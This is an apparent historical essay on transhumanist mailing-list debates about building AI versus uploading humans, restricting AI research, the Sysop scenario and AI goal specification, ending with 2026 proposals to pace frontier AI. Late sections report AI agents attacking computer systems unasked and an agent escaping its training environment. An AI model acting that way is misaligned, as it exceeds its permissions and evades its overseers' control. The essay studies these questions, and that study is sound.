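The first problem is how a mind can choose without a goal. It might face two buttons and be sure that one is better to press, without knowing what "better" means. Each button has a 50 per cent chance of being the right one, so the mind has no reason to press either. Yudkowsky argued that it could try to find out what "better" means, or create something more intelligent to do so. He thought superintelligences were more likely than people to succeed, "and that differential is all I need to make choices".

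But a superintelligence would also need some way to recognise the answer, and if nothing is right independently of what minds want, no answer exists. Den Otter imagined a superintelligence announcing that the meaning of life was X and that X required everyone to die, and then a smarter one calling it a moron and explaining that the answer was Y.

Occam's Razor does not help either, since it is a rule about what to believe. A mind can believe that it is one of billions, with no special place in the universe, and still prefer to be the one that survives. Selfishness also isn't obviously complicated. When Yudkowsky asked den Otter how he would program it, den Otter replied, "Make survival the Prime Directive." Yudkowsky objected that goals supplied at the start were unnecessary and unstable, an idea he had developed in his design for an AI. Writing a program that does "what is right" looks much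 harder, because the programmer has to say what that means or explain how the program could find out.

A mind that knew what was right might not care about doing it. In December 1998, Bostrom (1998) told Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would be able to work out what people meant by words such as "good", but that its makers would still have to give it "a strong desire to live by this moral system". In his 1999 argument, Yudkowsky treated understanding what is right and wanting to do it as the same thing.

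Yudkowsky later gave up the argument. In December 2004 he wrote that he had been "so mistaken" about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. "Inevitable" describes his earliest posts better than those of 1999. In August 1999 he wrote that he had at first believed superintelligences would certainly be nice, but had since concluded that he did not have "the vaguest idea" what absolute good was. He still thought that year that reasoning led to altruism without anyone designing it to. By 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he was treating benevolence as something designers would have to build into an AI's architecture.

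In 2008 Yudkowsky rejected the question he and den Otter had tried to answer. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* argues that asking what "AIs" will do is a trick question, because the word covers every possible mind that is not a human or an animal. Two AIs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. If so, superintelligences need not all want the same thing, and neither man could have worked out in 1999 what every one of them would want.

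### Where the 50 per cent came from

Yudkowsky gave his 50 per cent chance of benevolence because the evidence seemed to conflict, not because of the argument for altruism. Much of that evidence was the lack of any sign of other civilisations in the sky. Some visible galaxies are so much older than ours that he thought other civilisations must have created superintelligences long ago. Greedy superintelligences should have spread at nearly the speed of light and consumed the Earth already, while kind ones that wanted other species to join them should have sent robots to help. He couldn't think of any motive that fitted what astronomers saw.

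Den Otter suggested that intelligent life might be extremely rare and that humans might be the first. Yudkowsky was 95 per cent certain that humans weren't the first, for reasons that depended on his views about consciousness. If den Otter was right, people couldn't learn what superintelligences want by observing the sky.

The estimate was also unstable. Yudkowsky wrote that it was 30 per cent on some days and 10 or 70 on others, so "you might as well split the difference and call it a coin-flip". He added that AI would be humanity's best chance even at 10 per cent, a conclusion that depended on his view of the alternatives, including an upload.

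### Brains that did not evolve to be modified

Yudkowsky thought an upload would be less safe than an AI even for the person uploaded. On 28 July he wrote that "from a completely selfish viewpoint" he would trust an AI before he trusted an upgraded version of himself. He thought human minds were too messy and "NOT designed to tolerate architectural changes", and he considered the risk of destructive insanity far higher for an upload.

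Natural selection adapts each part of the brain to work with the others as they are. Our ancestors never had to stay sane after their memory was doubled or their emotions were rewired, so humans did not evolve to withstand such changes. A change that improves one ability may disturb several others. The upload might not notice, because it would have to judge the result with the mind that had just changed.

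A programmer can plan for changes to an AI. In Yudkowsky's design, ordinary subgoals would do what emotions do for people, and the AI would keep each one only while it served the main goals. If caution stopped being useful, the AI could drop it without damaging anything else. A human who tried to remove fear would have to alter parts of the brain that are connected to much of the rest.

Den Otter answered that an AI would start as "a (no doubt flawed) human creation", so he saw no reason to trust it more than its programmers. On 1 August Yudkowsky sarcastically dismissed the idea that evolution was a more trustworthy designer than a human, especially for making a mind that could be upgraded, which evolution had never selected for. He wrote that he would believe den Otter could upgrade himself faster than a seed AI when den Otter outswam a nuclear submarine. Four days later den Otter replied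 that the original program would have bugs, which the AI might amplify as it rewrote itself. He added that somebody might slip in a virus, or the military might build the first AI and put it in a cruise missile.

The submarine comparison was about speed and did not address den Otter's worry about errors. Yudkowsky was also comparing a real brain with an AI that nobody had built, and he assumed that the AI's design would be clean. In a 2004 discussion on SL4, Michael Wilson, who counted himself among those trying to build an AI, predicted that most such projects would write only part of the program by hand and use simulated evolution for the rest. He expected this to ruin any safeguards the programmers had included.

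Wilson was wrong about the method but right that builders would not write most of the mind themselves. The makers of today's neural networks understand only some of what happens inside them. These networks are easier to copy, test and inspect than a brain, but they are not the clean, elegant programs that Yudkowsky said he would trust with his life.

### What a human starts with

The best reason to start with a human mind is that it already has human goals. A mind built to be modifiable could start with the wrong goals, and a design that preserved them perfectly through many upgrades would then make matters worse.

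Den Otter hardly used this argument, because he didn't expect to keep his personality. He wrote that he was no longer who he had been at two, five or twelve, and was in some respects the opposite. He added that drugs and dreams could also change people almost beyond recognition. He would accept any change as long as he stayed conscious and "reasonably in control". Yudkowsky asked whether, if two programs ended up in exactly the same state, it would matter that one had started as den Otter and the other as Bill Gates. It mattered to den Otter, because he wanted to feel "the glory of ascension" himself. But if the two would end up the same, no one else would need to care which one it was.

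Bostrom had given a better reason to value a human starting point. Yudkowsky had argued in the 1998 exchange that, since nobody knew what was objectively right, people should create a greater intelligence to find out. Bostrom replied that people already know quite a lot about what is right. For example, probably everyone on the list knew that it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. He accepted that human morality might be an accident of evolution, but argued that the laws of physics might be arbitrary too and were no less real for it. He thought it good for superintelligent posthumans to exist, and also good for people alive at the time to become them. In his view, it would be right to postpone the Singularity by a year if that would greatly improve everyone's chance of surviving it.

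An upload would already have that moral knowledge, so nobody would have to write it down. A decent doctor trying to reduce the number of people with cancer does not need a rule against killing the patients. A programmer building a mind from scratch has to provide the equivalent of everything the doctor takes for granted, or a reliable way for the machine to learn it. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly thought an AI produced by extending brain emulation would "at least begin with something like our values", according to *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis”*, a summary on the forum LessWrong.

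The variety of possible AIs strengthens this argument. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* argues that humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture, whereas AIs do not. A random person is therefore much more predictable than a random AI. But humans include murderers and dictators, and even someone who has always been kind has probably never had power that nobody could resist.

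The choice therefore depends on how likely the mind is to start with good values and how well it keeps them. To use invented figures, suppose a carefully chosen person has a 90 per cent chance of starting with good enough values and a 1 per cent chance of losing them at each major redesign. Suppose also that an AI has a 40 per cent chance of starting with good enough values and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing them at each major redesign.

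| Number of redesigns | Chance that the upload still has good values | Chance that the AI still has good values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 40% |
| 100 | 33% | 36% |
| 500 | Less than 1% | 24% |

With these figures, the upload is the better choice for up to about ninety redesigns, and the AI is better after that. The case for starting with humans is much stronger for someone who would stop once people were clever enough to solve a particular problem than for someone who wants to become a Power, as Den Otter did.

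### Yudkowsky's case in 2006

Yudkowsky compared AI and enhancement most fully in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. The draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) is dated 31 August, and he announced it as the "new standard introductory material on Friendly AI". By then he no longer expected reasoning to make an AI good. He thought a powerful AI would be fatal unless somebody deliberately designed it to care about people.

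Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, told readers to ask whether an enhanced human could come first before asking whether that would be desirable, so they wouldn't get attached to an impossible option. His extreme case was uploading, which means simulating a human brain on a computer. The computer would need far more power than the brain itself because it would have to reproduce every accident of biology that affected thought. Scanning the brain would probably require molecular nanotechnology, which could also produce a desktop computer more powerful than all human brains combined. Scientists would have had very detailed pictures of working neurons for years before that. To make the upload more intelligent, they would also have to understand how the brain produces intelligence. Anyone with this technology and knowledge could probably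 have built an AI already.

He compared building an AI to building a 747, and upgrading a human to inflating a bird to the size of a 747. Building the plane from scratch is hard, but engineers who started with a bird would still have to learn aerodynamics.

The chapter also restated his 1999 warning about insanity more carefully. Shifting the balance of a brain's chemical signals can be enough to trigger schizophrenia, and the parts of the brain work only within narrow limits. The further an enhancement moves them from the conditions they evolved for, the greater the danger to the person's sanity. An insane person much smarter than anyone else would be a global risk, since they might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI.

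Milder enhancement might be safer, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would help. Caffeine or the drug piracetam might make some people a little sharper, but not much cleverer than Einstein. He suggested that if a treatment could not take anyone beyond the existing human range, it might be more productive to find an extremely clever person and give them the problem. But people that clever are rare, and a treatment that turned thousands of good researchers into excellent ones could help a great deal without making anyone superhuman.

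He now saw safety advantages in both approaches. A "nice human", he wrote, starts with all the moral complexity that people mean by a friendly decision. But designers could make an AI stable under repeated self-improvement and surround it with several layers of precautions, which natural selection had not done for the brain. "Not everything that clanks is your enemy," he wrote, "and not everything that squishes is your friend." In 1999 he had thought an AI gave anything people wanted to preserve its best chance of surviving, although he put even that chance at zero. He now thought a human had an important advantage that designers would have to work to give an AI.

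Yudkowsky also drew a narrower conclusion, that people should not give up work on Friendly AI in the hope that enhanced humans would do it better. That plan would fail catastrophically if enhancement took longer than AI. He feared regulators would forbid enhancement experiments, and pointed out that even geniuses take years to learn their subject. If AI turned out to be far harder than enhancement, continuing to work on Friendly AI would do no harm. This argument is a good reason for some people to keep working on AI safety, but it does not show that anybody should hurry to build an AI.

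He wrote that he did not "assign strong confidence" to the claim that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing people. He might "switch jobs" if somebody found an easier and safer method that was powerful enough to matter. He later became more favourable to enhancement, as the title of Daniel Faggella's interview with him, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, suggests.

### What competition could remove

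Even if uploads stayed sane and kept their values, competition among them might produce a world that people would not value. Hanson had argued in 1994 that the uploads most willing to copy themselves and work for little pay would soon outnumber the rest. This worried Bostrom more than it worried Hanson. In November 1999, Bostrom sent a letter to the editor of *Nature* arguing that the posthumans in an article by the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling were far too human. He wrote that uploads, being software, could copy themselves in a fraction of a second and would soon run short of computing power. The winners would be those that had "cast away all human rudiments" that did not help them reproduce.

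The values of a population of uploads can change even if no individual changes. Suppose there are a thousand uploads, one of whom cares only about work, and the worker's copies double in the time the others take to grow by half. After 25 rounds there are about 34 million copies of the worker and 25 million of everybody else. Each copy has exactly the values of the person it came from, but most of the population has no interest in music or friendship.

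Bostrom returned to the subject in 2004, when he told SL4 that he had finished *The Future of Human Evolution*, an essay he had begun in 2001. He said it was about how some "upward" evolutionary paths could lead to "dystopian outcomes". In the discussion that followed, Sebastian Hagen suggested that a little inefficiency in minds might not matter, because if two civilisations met, one would probably be too far ahead for it to make a difference. Wilson replied that the danger was competition within a single civilisation. He expected minds without human-style subjective experience to reason more efficiently and so outcompete minds that kept it.

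Hagen then offered himself as an example, saying that turning himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he did after uploading. He also asked why humour, love, art, friendship and sport should determine the value of human life. Wilson asked what else human life consisted of, and said that Hagen's cheerful willingness to change himself in this way was exactly what worried him. He pointed out that Hagen might mean that he would stop wanting leisure, which would alter his goals, or that he would remove his subjective experience, which would alter how he thought. Wilson believed that removing subjective experience would also destroy empathy, because people understand others' feelings partly through their own.

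Other members were less alarmed. Jeff Medina doubted that a mind would gain anything useful by removing experience, since blind people are no more competitive than people who can see. Peter McCluskey thought that people who found two of their goals in conflict would give up the less important one. Wilson answered that people's goals are not that orderly. Much of what they care about is implicit in how their brains work, so they could lose it in a redesign without deciding to give it up.

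If Medina was right, competition would be much less likely to remove experience, but it could still favour people who gave up leisure. Even without competitive pressure, Hagen, an ordinary human with human values, was already thinking of discarding some of those values.

Wilson thought the answer was to limit competition. If nobody could gain control of everyone else's resources by being more efficient, the less efficient minds would only take longer to do things, and he asked, "what's the hurry?" He saw Hagen's plan as an argument for what Bostrom called a singleton, a single power strong enough to enforce such limits. As an alternative, he considered a procedure that would block changes like Hagen's until everybody they might affect had understood and approved them. Either way, people who had started as humans would still depend on something more powerful than themselves to protect what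 they valued, and den Otter had wanted to upload to avoid that dependence.

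## Whether AI could be held back

People who trusted uploads more than machines still needed a way to stop others from building an AI first. Den Otter had said only that people should strongly discourage building one. In June 2002 Eugen Leitl, who had argued since 1999 that AI would be easier to create than an upload, proposed restricting AI research until people had a better chance of surviving it. He defended the idea on Extropians for most of a week, mainly against Yudkowsky, who thought restrictions would make things worse.

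### The window of vulnerability

Leitl had described the danger in May 2001. Hardware was improving much faster than people's ability to program it, so he expected the world to fill with networked computers running bloated, inefficient software. Somebody might then use artificial evolution to breed an AI that used the same machines far better. If it got onto the network, people would soon lose control of it and might die as a side effect of its growth. Leitl called this outcome the Blight, a name from one of Vinge's novels.

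He added that the brain has no clean design for engineers to simplify, so they would have to simulate its neurons in detail, and the first uploads would be slow and use a lot of power. An AI that had evolved on the same hardware would be many orders of magnitude more efficient.

On 8 June 2002, Leitl turned this into a policy. He wrote that experiments with self-improving AI could kill "slowtime flesh people", who think at the speed of neurons and depend on a vulnerable ecology. While that risk remained, he wanted to cut back such experiments, starting with the most dangerous, and do more work on technologies that would make people less vulnerable. He considered AI at the level of an insect or a small mammal fairly safe, but wanted to discourage groups trying to reach general human-level AI.

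The window of vulnerability would close as people moved to a faster "substrate" (the physical system a mind runs on). A parliament of biological people needs months to pass a law, and a self-improving AI might redesign itself many times before the vote. Uploads could think faster and would not need the Earth's ecology. Leitl expected the danger to end gradually. People would keep blocking particular routes to AI until they felt safe, and eventually they could deal with a runaway AI "in person, and as meaningful players".

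His own account of uploading implies that the restrictions on AI would have to last well beyond the first working upload. If the first uploads were far less efficient than an AI on the same hardware, they could not match one until somebody had substantially redesigned them. By then, some uploads might be as dangerous as an AI. In 2001 he had expected uploads to keep improving until nobody could tell them from AIs, and had worried that those who got ahead would lose patience with everyone else.

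Leitl told Yudkowsky that he did not trust him to launch a self-improving AI, friendly or otherwise, and added, "Nor do I trust anybody who goes on two legs with this." This was because he thought no human could foresee how such a system would develop. He saw value in research on making AI friendly, especially if somebody could produce a watertight argument, but said Yudkowsky was "not making much sense" so far.

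Lee Corbin, another member, had argued that somebody somewhere would build an AI whatever anyone else did. Leitl answered that Corbin was treating this as certain and assuming that nobody could intervene. He thought people could block the easy routes to AI, and that the remaining ones needed so many resources that a secret project was unlikely to succeed and stay secret.

### Yudkowsky's case against slowing down

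In his longest reply, on 9 June, Yudkowsky argued that restrictions on AI would stop the wrong people. They would slow nonprofit and university research before commercial research, commercial research before military research, and liberal democracies before rogue states. The groups most willing to obey would drop out, and the eventual winner would probably be less careful. Corbin similarly feared that the first successful builders would be the ones who left out whatever might have saved his life.

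Yudkowsky also thought Leitl had the technologies in an impossible order. Uploading millions of people would take enormous computing power, and he asked how the world could have that much without somebody using the computers "lying around in the basement" to create an AI. When Yudkowsky had asked the day before how uploading could come first, Leitl replied that "obviously" people would advance the alternatives while preventing anyone from building a seed AI, but he didn't explain how they would do this.

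Leitl's 2001 estimate seems to support Yudkowsky here, since it implies that a computer able to run an upload could run a far more powerful AI. But Leitl also expected that evolving an AI would take vastly more hardware than running the finished program, so there might be a period in which people could run uploads but could not yet evolve an AI. He never showed that this period would occur or that it would last long enough.

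Yudkowsky's most persistent complaint was that Leitl had no plan. In a chat room, Leitl had once sketched a future in which a few uploads would hold off on making themselves more intelligent. They would scan a few million other people, suspend them, scatter them over the solar system and then end their restraint. Yudkowsky thought this was far too hard to do. Leitl called the scenario an improvised example too "idiotic" for general discussion, and objected to Yudkowsky's claim that he had wanted to upload people by force. When Yudkowsky demanded a replacement, Leitl wrote that he didn't have a specific scenario, because he was "just a monkey".

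Leitl modeled the Singularity as a set of exponential processes, each starting at some point in a world that otherwise changed slowly. In his model, people could influence how many of these processes started and how strongly each one fed on its own progress. "How?" Yudkowsky asked. "Act of Congress? Waving magic wand?" He objected that Leitl had not connected either variable to anything anyone could do.

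The complaint was fair, but Yudkowsky asked for more than a case for delay requires. People can have good reason to postpone a dangerous experiment before they know how to make it safe, if they can use the time to find out. Yudkowsky saw little to gain from waiting because he expected only two possible outcomes, a successful Singularity or extinction, and thought every year of delay added to the risk of extinction.

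### What restriction would take

Rafal Smigrodzki joined the argument on 12 June with *Fluffy bunnies and the FAI* (Smigrodzki, 2002), writing that Leitl's idea felt "much more congenial" but that he was afraid Yudkowsky was right. He expected a hostile AI to appear long before any uploads could protect people from it. He therefore thought the best course was an "escape forward", deliberately building a friendly one. He asked Leitl how many policemen and soldiers a ban would need, and what kind of laws.

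Leitl said he had no time for a proper analysis, but he gave a list the next day:

- Make vendors liable for insecure software, so that an escaped program would find fewer computers it could take over.
- Break up the existing monopolies (he presumably meant Microsoft above all), so that the world's computers would be less alike.
- Build equipment that could monitor network traffic in real time and split the network into isolated parts, with separate circuits for shutting machines down.
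- Track hardware purchases, published research and competent AI researchers.
- Allow dangerous research only under strict containment.

He admitted that none of this was guaranteed to work. He thought it would lower the risk with tolerable drawbacks, and that some of it would be worth doing anyway.

Smigrodzki went through the list the same day. Most AI researchers said they wanted to develop AI on local machines, so network controls would affect only its spread, by which time it would be too late. Breaking up monopolies might speed up invention, the opposite of what Leitl needed. Tracking people and hardware would require controls far more intrusive than the American limits on exporting cryptography, which had failed.

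He also expected AI to become harder to hold back. He thought that by 2020 a desktop computer would match the hardware of a human brain, and people could download programs for many of the simpler parts of thinking. Even a group of ordinary religious fanatics might then "cobble together a god". To prevent this, governments would have to watch every computer and every programmer, which would require political union with China and Russia or a nuclear war against them. Without a union, rival military laboratories would build superhuman AI long before the fanatics did. He doubted that governments would be frightened enough to act until an AI told them they were no longer in charge.

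Leitl compared his proposal to the rules for genetic engineering with dangerous pathogens. That work needs trained experts, large facilities and specialized supplies, so governments can regulate it. He argued that a big AI project would be at least as conspicuous, because a large computing facility is harder to hide than a cannabis farm and people would notice if several leading researchers suddenly disappeared. He called the 2020 date bogus and guessed that suitable hardware would not exist before 2040, though he admitted the number was meaningless.

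The two men's underlying disagreement was about how much computing power it takes to create an AI. If it takes a huge facility, governments have only a few places to inspect. If a few programmers can do it on ordinary machines, nobody can police it without watching everyone. Michael Roy Ames (2002) assumed the latter when he wrote that controlling such experiments was "literally impossible" because there were millions of suitable computers.

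Leitl was closer to the truth about this. Nobody built a superhuman mind on a desktop computer in 2020, and the leading models of 2026 come from a few companies that train them in enormous data centres. He was also right about what would be difficult. When Smigrodzki quoted an AI researcher's estimate that a mind would need a few hundred thousand lines of code, Leitl replied that this left out the program's state, "where all the details lie". In today's neural networks, the code is short and nearly all the system's information is in billions of numbers set during training. But Leitl expected people to find those details through simulated evolution, and he thought it would take longer than it did.

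Smigrodzki's political objection still applies if AI is built in data centres rather than on desktop computers, because rival states can see each other's data centres and still refuse to close their own. He underestimated how much of the competition would be commercial, but companies had at least as strong a motive to continue as the military laboratories he had in mind.

Smigrodzki found it odd that Leitl was so angry with Yudkowsky, since Leitl believed that AI researchers were incompetent and that human-level AI was decades away. Leitl conceded that no existing project was a threat, and said that if he thought one had a chance he would use explosives instead of words. But he worried that Yudkowsky's ideas would motivate somebody more capable. Finney's objection that neither side had much evidence of progress in AI fitted Leitl's timetable better than Yudkowsky's, though slow progress also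 meant that Leitl's restrictions would have to last for decades.

### The Sysop Scenario

Leitl also opposed Yudkowsky because of what a successful AI might do. The Sysop Scenario took its name from the system operators, or "sysops", who ran online bulletin boards and controlled what their users could do. In it, one superintelligence would control the physical world at the lowest level, as an operating system controls a computer, and would enforce basic rules everywhere. Just as an operating system stops one program from overwriting another's memory, the superintelligence would give the equivalent of an error message to somebody who pointed a gun at a person who had not asked to be shot at.

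Leitl objected less to the rules themselves than to the fact that nobody could break them. He wrote that "absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil", whatever the character of the "local deity" in charge. An advantage of human agreements, in his view, is that people can revise them and no party to them is all-powerful. If the AI enforced a fixed version of the rules, society would stagnate. If it kept asking people for their views, the rules would be open to pressure and drift, and he did not want an AI interrupting his life to make him vote.

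Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. Societies already try to prevent murder and slavery, and he saw no moral difference between making a shot fail and threatening the shooter with life in prison, except that the threat caused fear and worked less well. He agreed that it would be "entirely evil" for the AI to adjust people's minds so that they never planned a crime. He also thought people might have more choices under a Sysop than they had in 2002. If several powerful beings shared control, he argued, they might need much harsher social rules to keep the peace.

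The comparison with physics leaves out that people choose moral rules and can choose badly, whereas nobody chose the law of gravity. When people can break a rule, they can resist it while they try to change it. Americans who hid escaped slaves in the 1850s were breaking federal law, and a perfect enforcer of that law would have sent every fugitive back. The Singularity Institute itself later used a similar example in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), which warned that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to restore slavery.

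Yudkowsky did not want fixed rules either, and much of the thread concerned whose morality an AI would learn and how. Leitl's objection would be much weaker if the AI could recognise a bad rule and change it, but people could do nothing if it failed to recognise one. Jim Fehlinger had raised this problem in March 2001, when he asked what would happen if the Sysop changed in some unforeseen way over an eternity and needed correcting. Yudkowsky answered that nobody would program an AI to be a Sysop and that a friendly superintelligence would make its own decision about the role, which still left everyone relying on its judgement.

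By June 2002 Yudkowsky regretted mentioning the subject. He told Leitl that the scenario was separate from Friendly AI because it also assumed that an AI could get control of the hardware level and would be right to do so. He had stopped promoting it, and blamed "inertia from earlier online writings" for the continuing arguments. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he later imagined a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background and vanish once nobody needed it, but added that he could not simply program an AI to do this.

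Leitl also had an enforcement problem, since a worldwide ban on AI research would need powerful enforcers. He could answer that governments make mistakes, compete with each other and sometimes fall, so people can escape from a bad policy. But Smigrodzki thought the ban would fail because of those same weaknesses.

### What depends on the claim that nobody can stop AI

People on the AI-first side often reasoned that since nobody could stop AI, somebody had to get its goals right. The institute's 2010 paper makes this reasoning explicit. It argues, in one sentence, that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give to whoever had it. It says the institute had "thus" concentrated on promoting Friendly AI.

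Even if people could stop AI for a time, its goals would still matter. If Leitl's restrictions had worked for forty years and somebody had then built a superintelligence, people would have needed its goals to be right as badly as in 2002, unless they had become strong enough to resist it. Only a permanent ban or such a change in people would have made the problem unimportant. Leitl saw some value in the research, though he opposed building anything with it.

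The claim does much more to justify building a seed AI quickly. A careful group might reasonably try to build one before a careless group does if someone will build one soon regardless. But if governments can hold everyone back, a group that doesn't yet know how to make its AI safe has a strong reason to wait. Because the institute was founded to build a superintelligence, being right about this mattered more for it than it would have for a group that only studied machine goals.

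Restrictions could also be useful without stopping AI. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a careful group has a 40 per cent chance of being first and would cause a disaster half the time, while its careless rivals would cause one 90 per cent of the time. The overall risk of disaster is 74 per cent. Now suppose that restrictions delay everyone but slow the careful group most, as Yudkowsky predicted, cutting its chance of being first to 10 per cent. If nobody learns anything during the delay, the risk rises to 86 per cent. But if researchers use the time to find better methods that lower the two groups' risks to 30 and 75 per cent, the overall risk falls to 70.5 per cent. Yudkowsky could therefore be wrong to oppose restrictions even if he is right about who would slow down first.

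The numbers don't include the danger from nanotechnology and war during the delay, which Yudkowsky considered severe. They also depend on better methods reaching the careless groups. In 2002 there was little reason to expect researchers to learn much, because nobody had an AI worth studying.

Some people thought at the time that the institute had dismissed politics too quickly. In May 2003 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted governments to regulate AI, wrote that the institute had made a "fundamental error" by not recognising how important the political process was to creating safe AI. His critique is preserved in Yudkowsky's reply. By 2010 the institute had moved somewhat closer to his view. The paper that called a treaty hard to enforce also recommended research on international cooperation and on avoiding an arms race that the least cautious competitor might win. It listed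 brain emulation as another possible route to safety.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", where "frontier" means the most capable AI. According to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Yudkowsky had used much the same observation to argue against restrictions. From this, the signatories concluded that the US government should support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, though they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

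Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that the industry had to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026, he argued, researchers could learn a great deal from models, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Such a slowdown would resemble the delay in the example above in which researchers find better methods, rather than the one in which nobody learns anything.

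In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI would build its own successors, and pace development of the most capable AI. Leitl would have recognised the inspections and controls, but he wanted to keep human-level AI from being built until people had left biology behind, which might have taken half a century. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, a point Yudkowsky had made about rogue states.

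OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is closer to Leitl's in that it also makes restrictions on AI depend partly on how people change. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring AI's progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and said companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

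Leitl trusted no human being to build a superhuman AI, and a milder form of that distrust has also returned. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Karpf objects to leaving the decision to the companies.

There is now some evidence that people can hold AI back for a while. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. OpenAI also said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. These were short interruptions at companies that governments could easily find, and they did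 not stop development elsewhere. A lasting limit would need the cooperation that Smigrodzki doubted governments could achieve. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that refused.

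## How AI-first thinking became work on machine goals

Building a new mind instead of enhancing a person means starting without that person's values. The builders then have to supply values themselves, unless the mind can find good ones on its own. In 1998, Yudkowsky expected an AI to find them and thought programmers should leave its goals alone. He later realized that nobody could skip goal specification, the problem of determining what an AI will want so that its success is good for people. By 2004, he was proposing a procedure by which an AI could work out what humanity would want.

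### An AI with no goals to start with

In September 1998, Yudkowsky announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a half-finished technical paper of about 210 kilobytes, which he also called "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". It grew out of a list he had begun of design features that would affect whether a human-level AI would soon become superhuman, which More had doubted.

One section was titled "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories obey built-in laws, the first of which forbids them to harm people. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to leave such laws out, and his directive was "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI."

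Mike Lorrey suggested having the AI work out which choice best served its own long-term rational self-interest, a rule he thought would leave it free and still make it behave well. Yudkowsky called this "slapping your own moral prejudices on the AI" and said that any goal the AI could not have thought of using pure logic was a "coercion". Lorrey insisted that an AI must have at least one primary goal. Yudkowsky replied that the programmer did not have to force one on it. He said he was speaking as a programmer, not as a moral philosopher, and that Lorrey's high moral purposes were exactly what he feared.

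The writer Damien Broderick asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky answered that it would be "suicidal" to add whatever coercions people liked just because nobody could be certain. But Broderick's question is also a problem for the directive, because programmers can't keep out an arbitrary goal if they don't recognise it as arbitrary.

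The AI still needed some way to choose what to do. Yudkowsky's answer was the "Interim Goal System", whose logic Yudkowsky set out for Bostrom in February 1999. Suppose an AI has no goals and must choose between options A and B. Let *p* be the chance that at least one goal has real value. If no goal has value, A and B are equally good, so:

expected advantage of A over B = *p* × (value of A − value of B, if something matters) + (1 − *p*) × 0

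Because the second term is always zero, the value of *p* cannot change which option is best, as long as it is above zero. The AI can therefore act as if something matters without believing that it does. Yudkowsky expected the AI to work out what to do from its general knowledge. For example, thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it, so thinking about the unknown goal would be worthwhile. He called such goals "interim" because the AI would follow them only until it discovered a real one.

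The algebra shows that the AI can ignore the possibility that nothing matters, but it doesn't show which option is better if something does. Yudkowsky's later argument for altruism had the same gap. He thought knowledge of the world would almost always supply a connection, but the one he worked out for Bostrom was the goal of thinking about the goal, which he admitted was trivial.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) expected that a superintelligence would at some point know of a goal with real value, rather than guess at one. He did not know what that goal might be, though he thought the experience of pleasure was the most plausible candidate. He believed that questions of morality were questions of truth, and that truths would survive repeated redesign better than arbitrary goals would. He saw an 85 per cent chance that logical goals would eventually be certain to win, at least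 in any AI that humans could design.

He thought the fate of humans would depend on whether superintelligences still needed atoms, whether they valued humans, and whether they would upgrade humans by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and said the arguments changed every month. He also gave a moderate probability to a superintelligence concluding that nothing had value, in which case its interim goals would collapse and it would stop acting.

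On this view, programmers did not need to specify a goal, because the AI would find the correct one if one existed. If somebody supplied a different goal, the AI would discard it or, worse, break down trying to keep it. Yudkowsky listed reasons why superintelligences might leave people's world recognisable, and one was that they might keep goals their programmers had given them. He considered this "totally improbable and incredibly dangerous" and warned readers not to try it.

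### Whether a supplied goal would last

Bostrom suggested giving superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value. In his view, if an objective morality existed, they could still discover it and change their values, and people could give them full control over their own motivations once the machines were intelligent enough not to make stupid mistakes.

Yudkowsky said he could live with programmers imposing a goal on the AI as the outcome of the debate, but he feared it would drive the AI insane. An AI with the goal "make humans happy" would know that its programmers had given it that goal. It could use this knowledge to work out for itself how much human happiness mattered, and would probably arrive at slightly different priorities, leaving it with two conflicting versions of the same goal. He preferred to give the AI knowledge from which it would reach the desired goals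 itself. He argued that programmers would have to guard an imposed goal with special code, but could protect an interim goal by explaining it in more detail.

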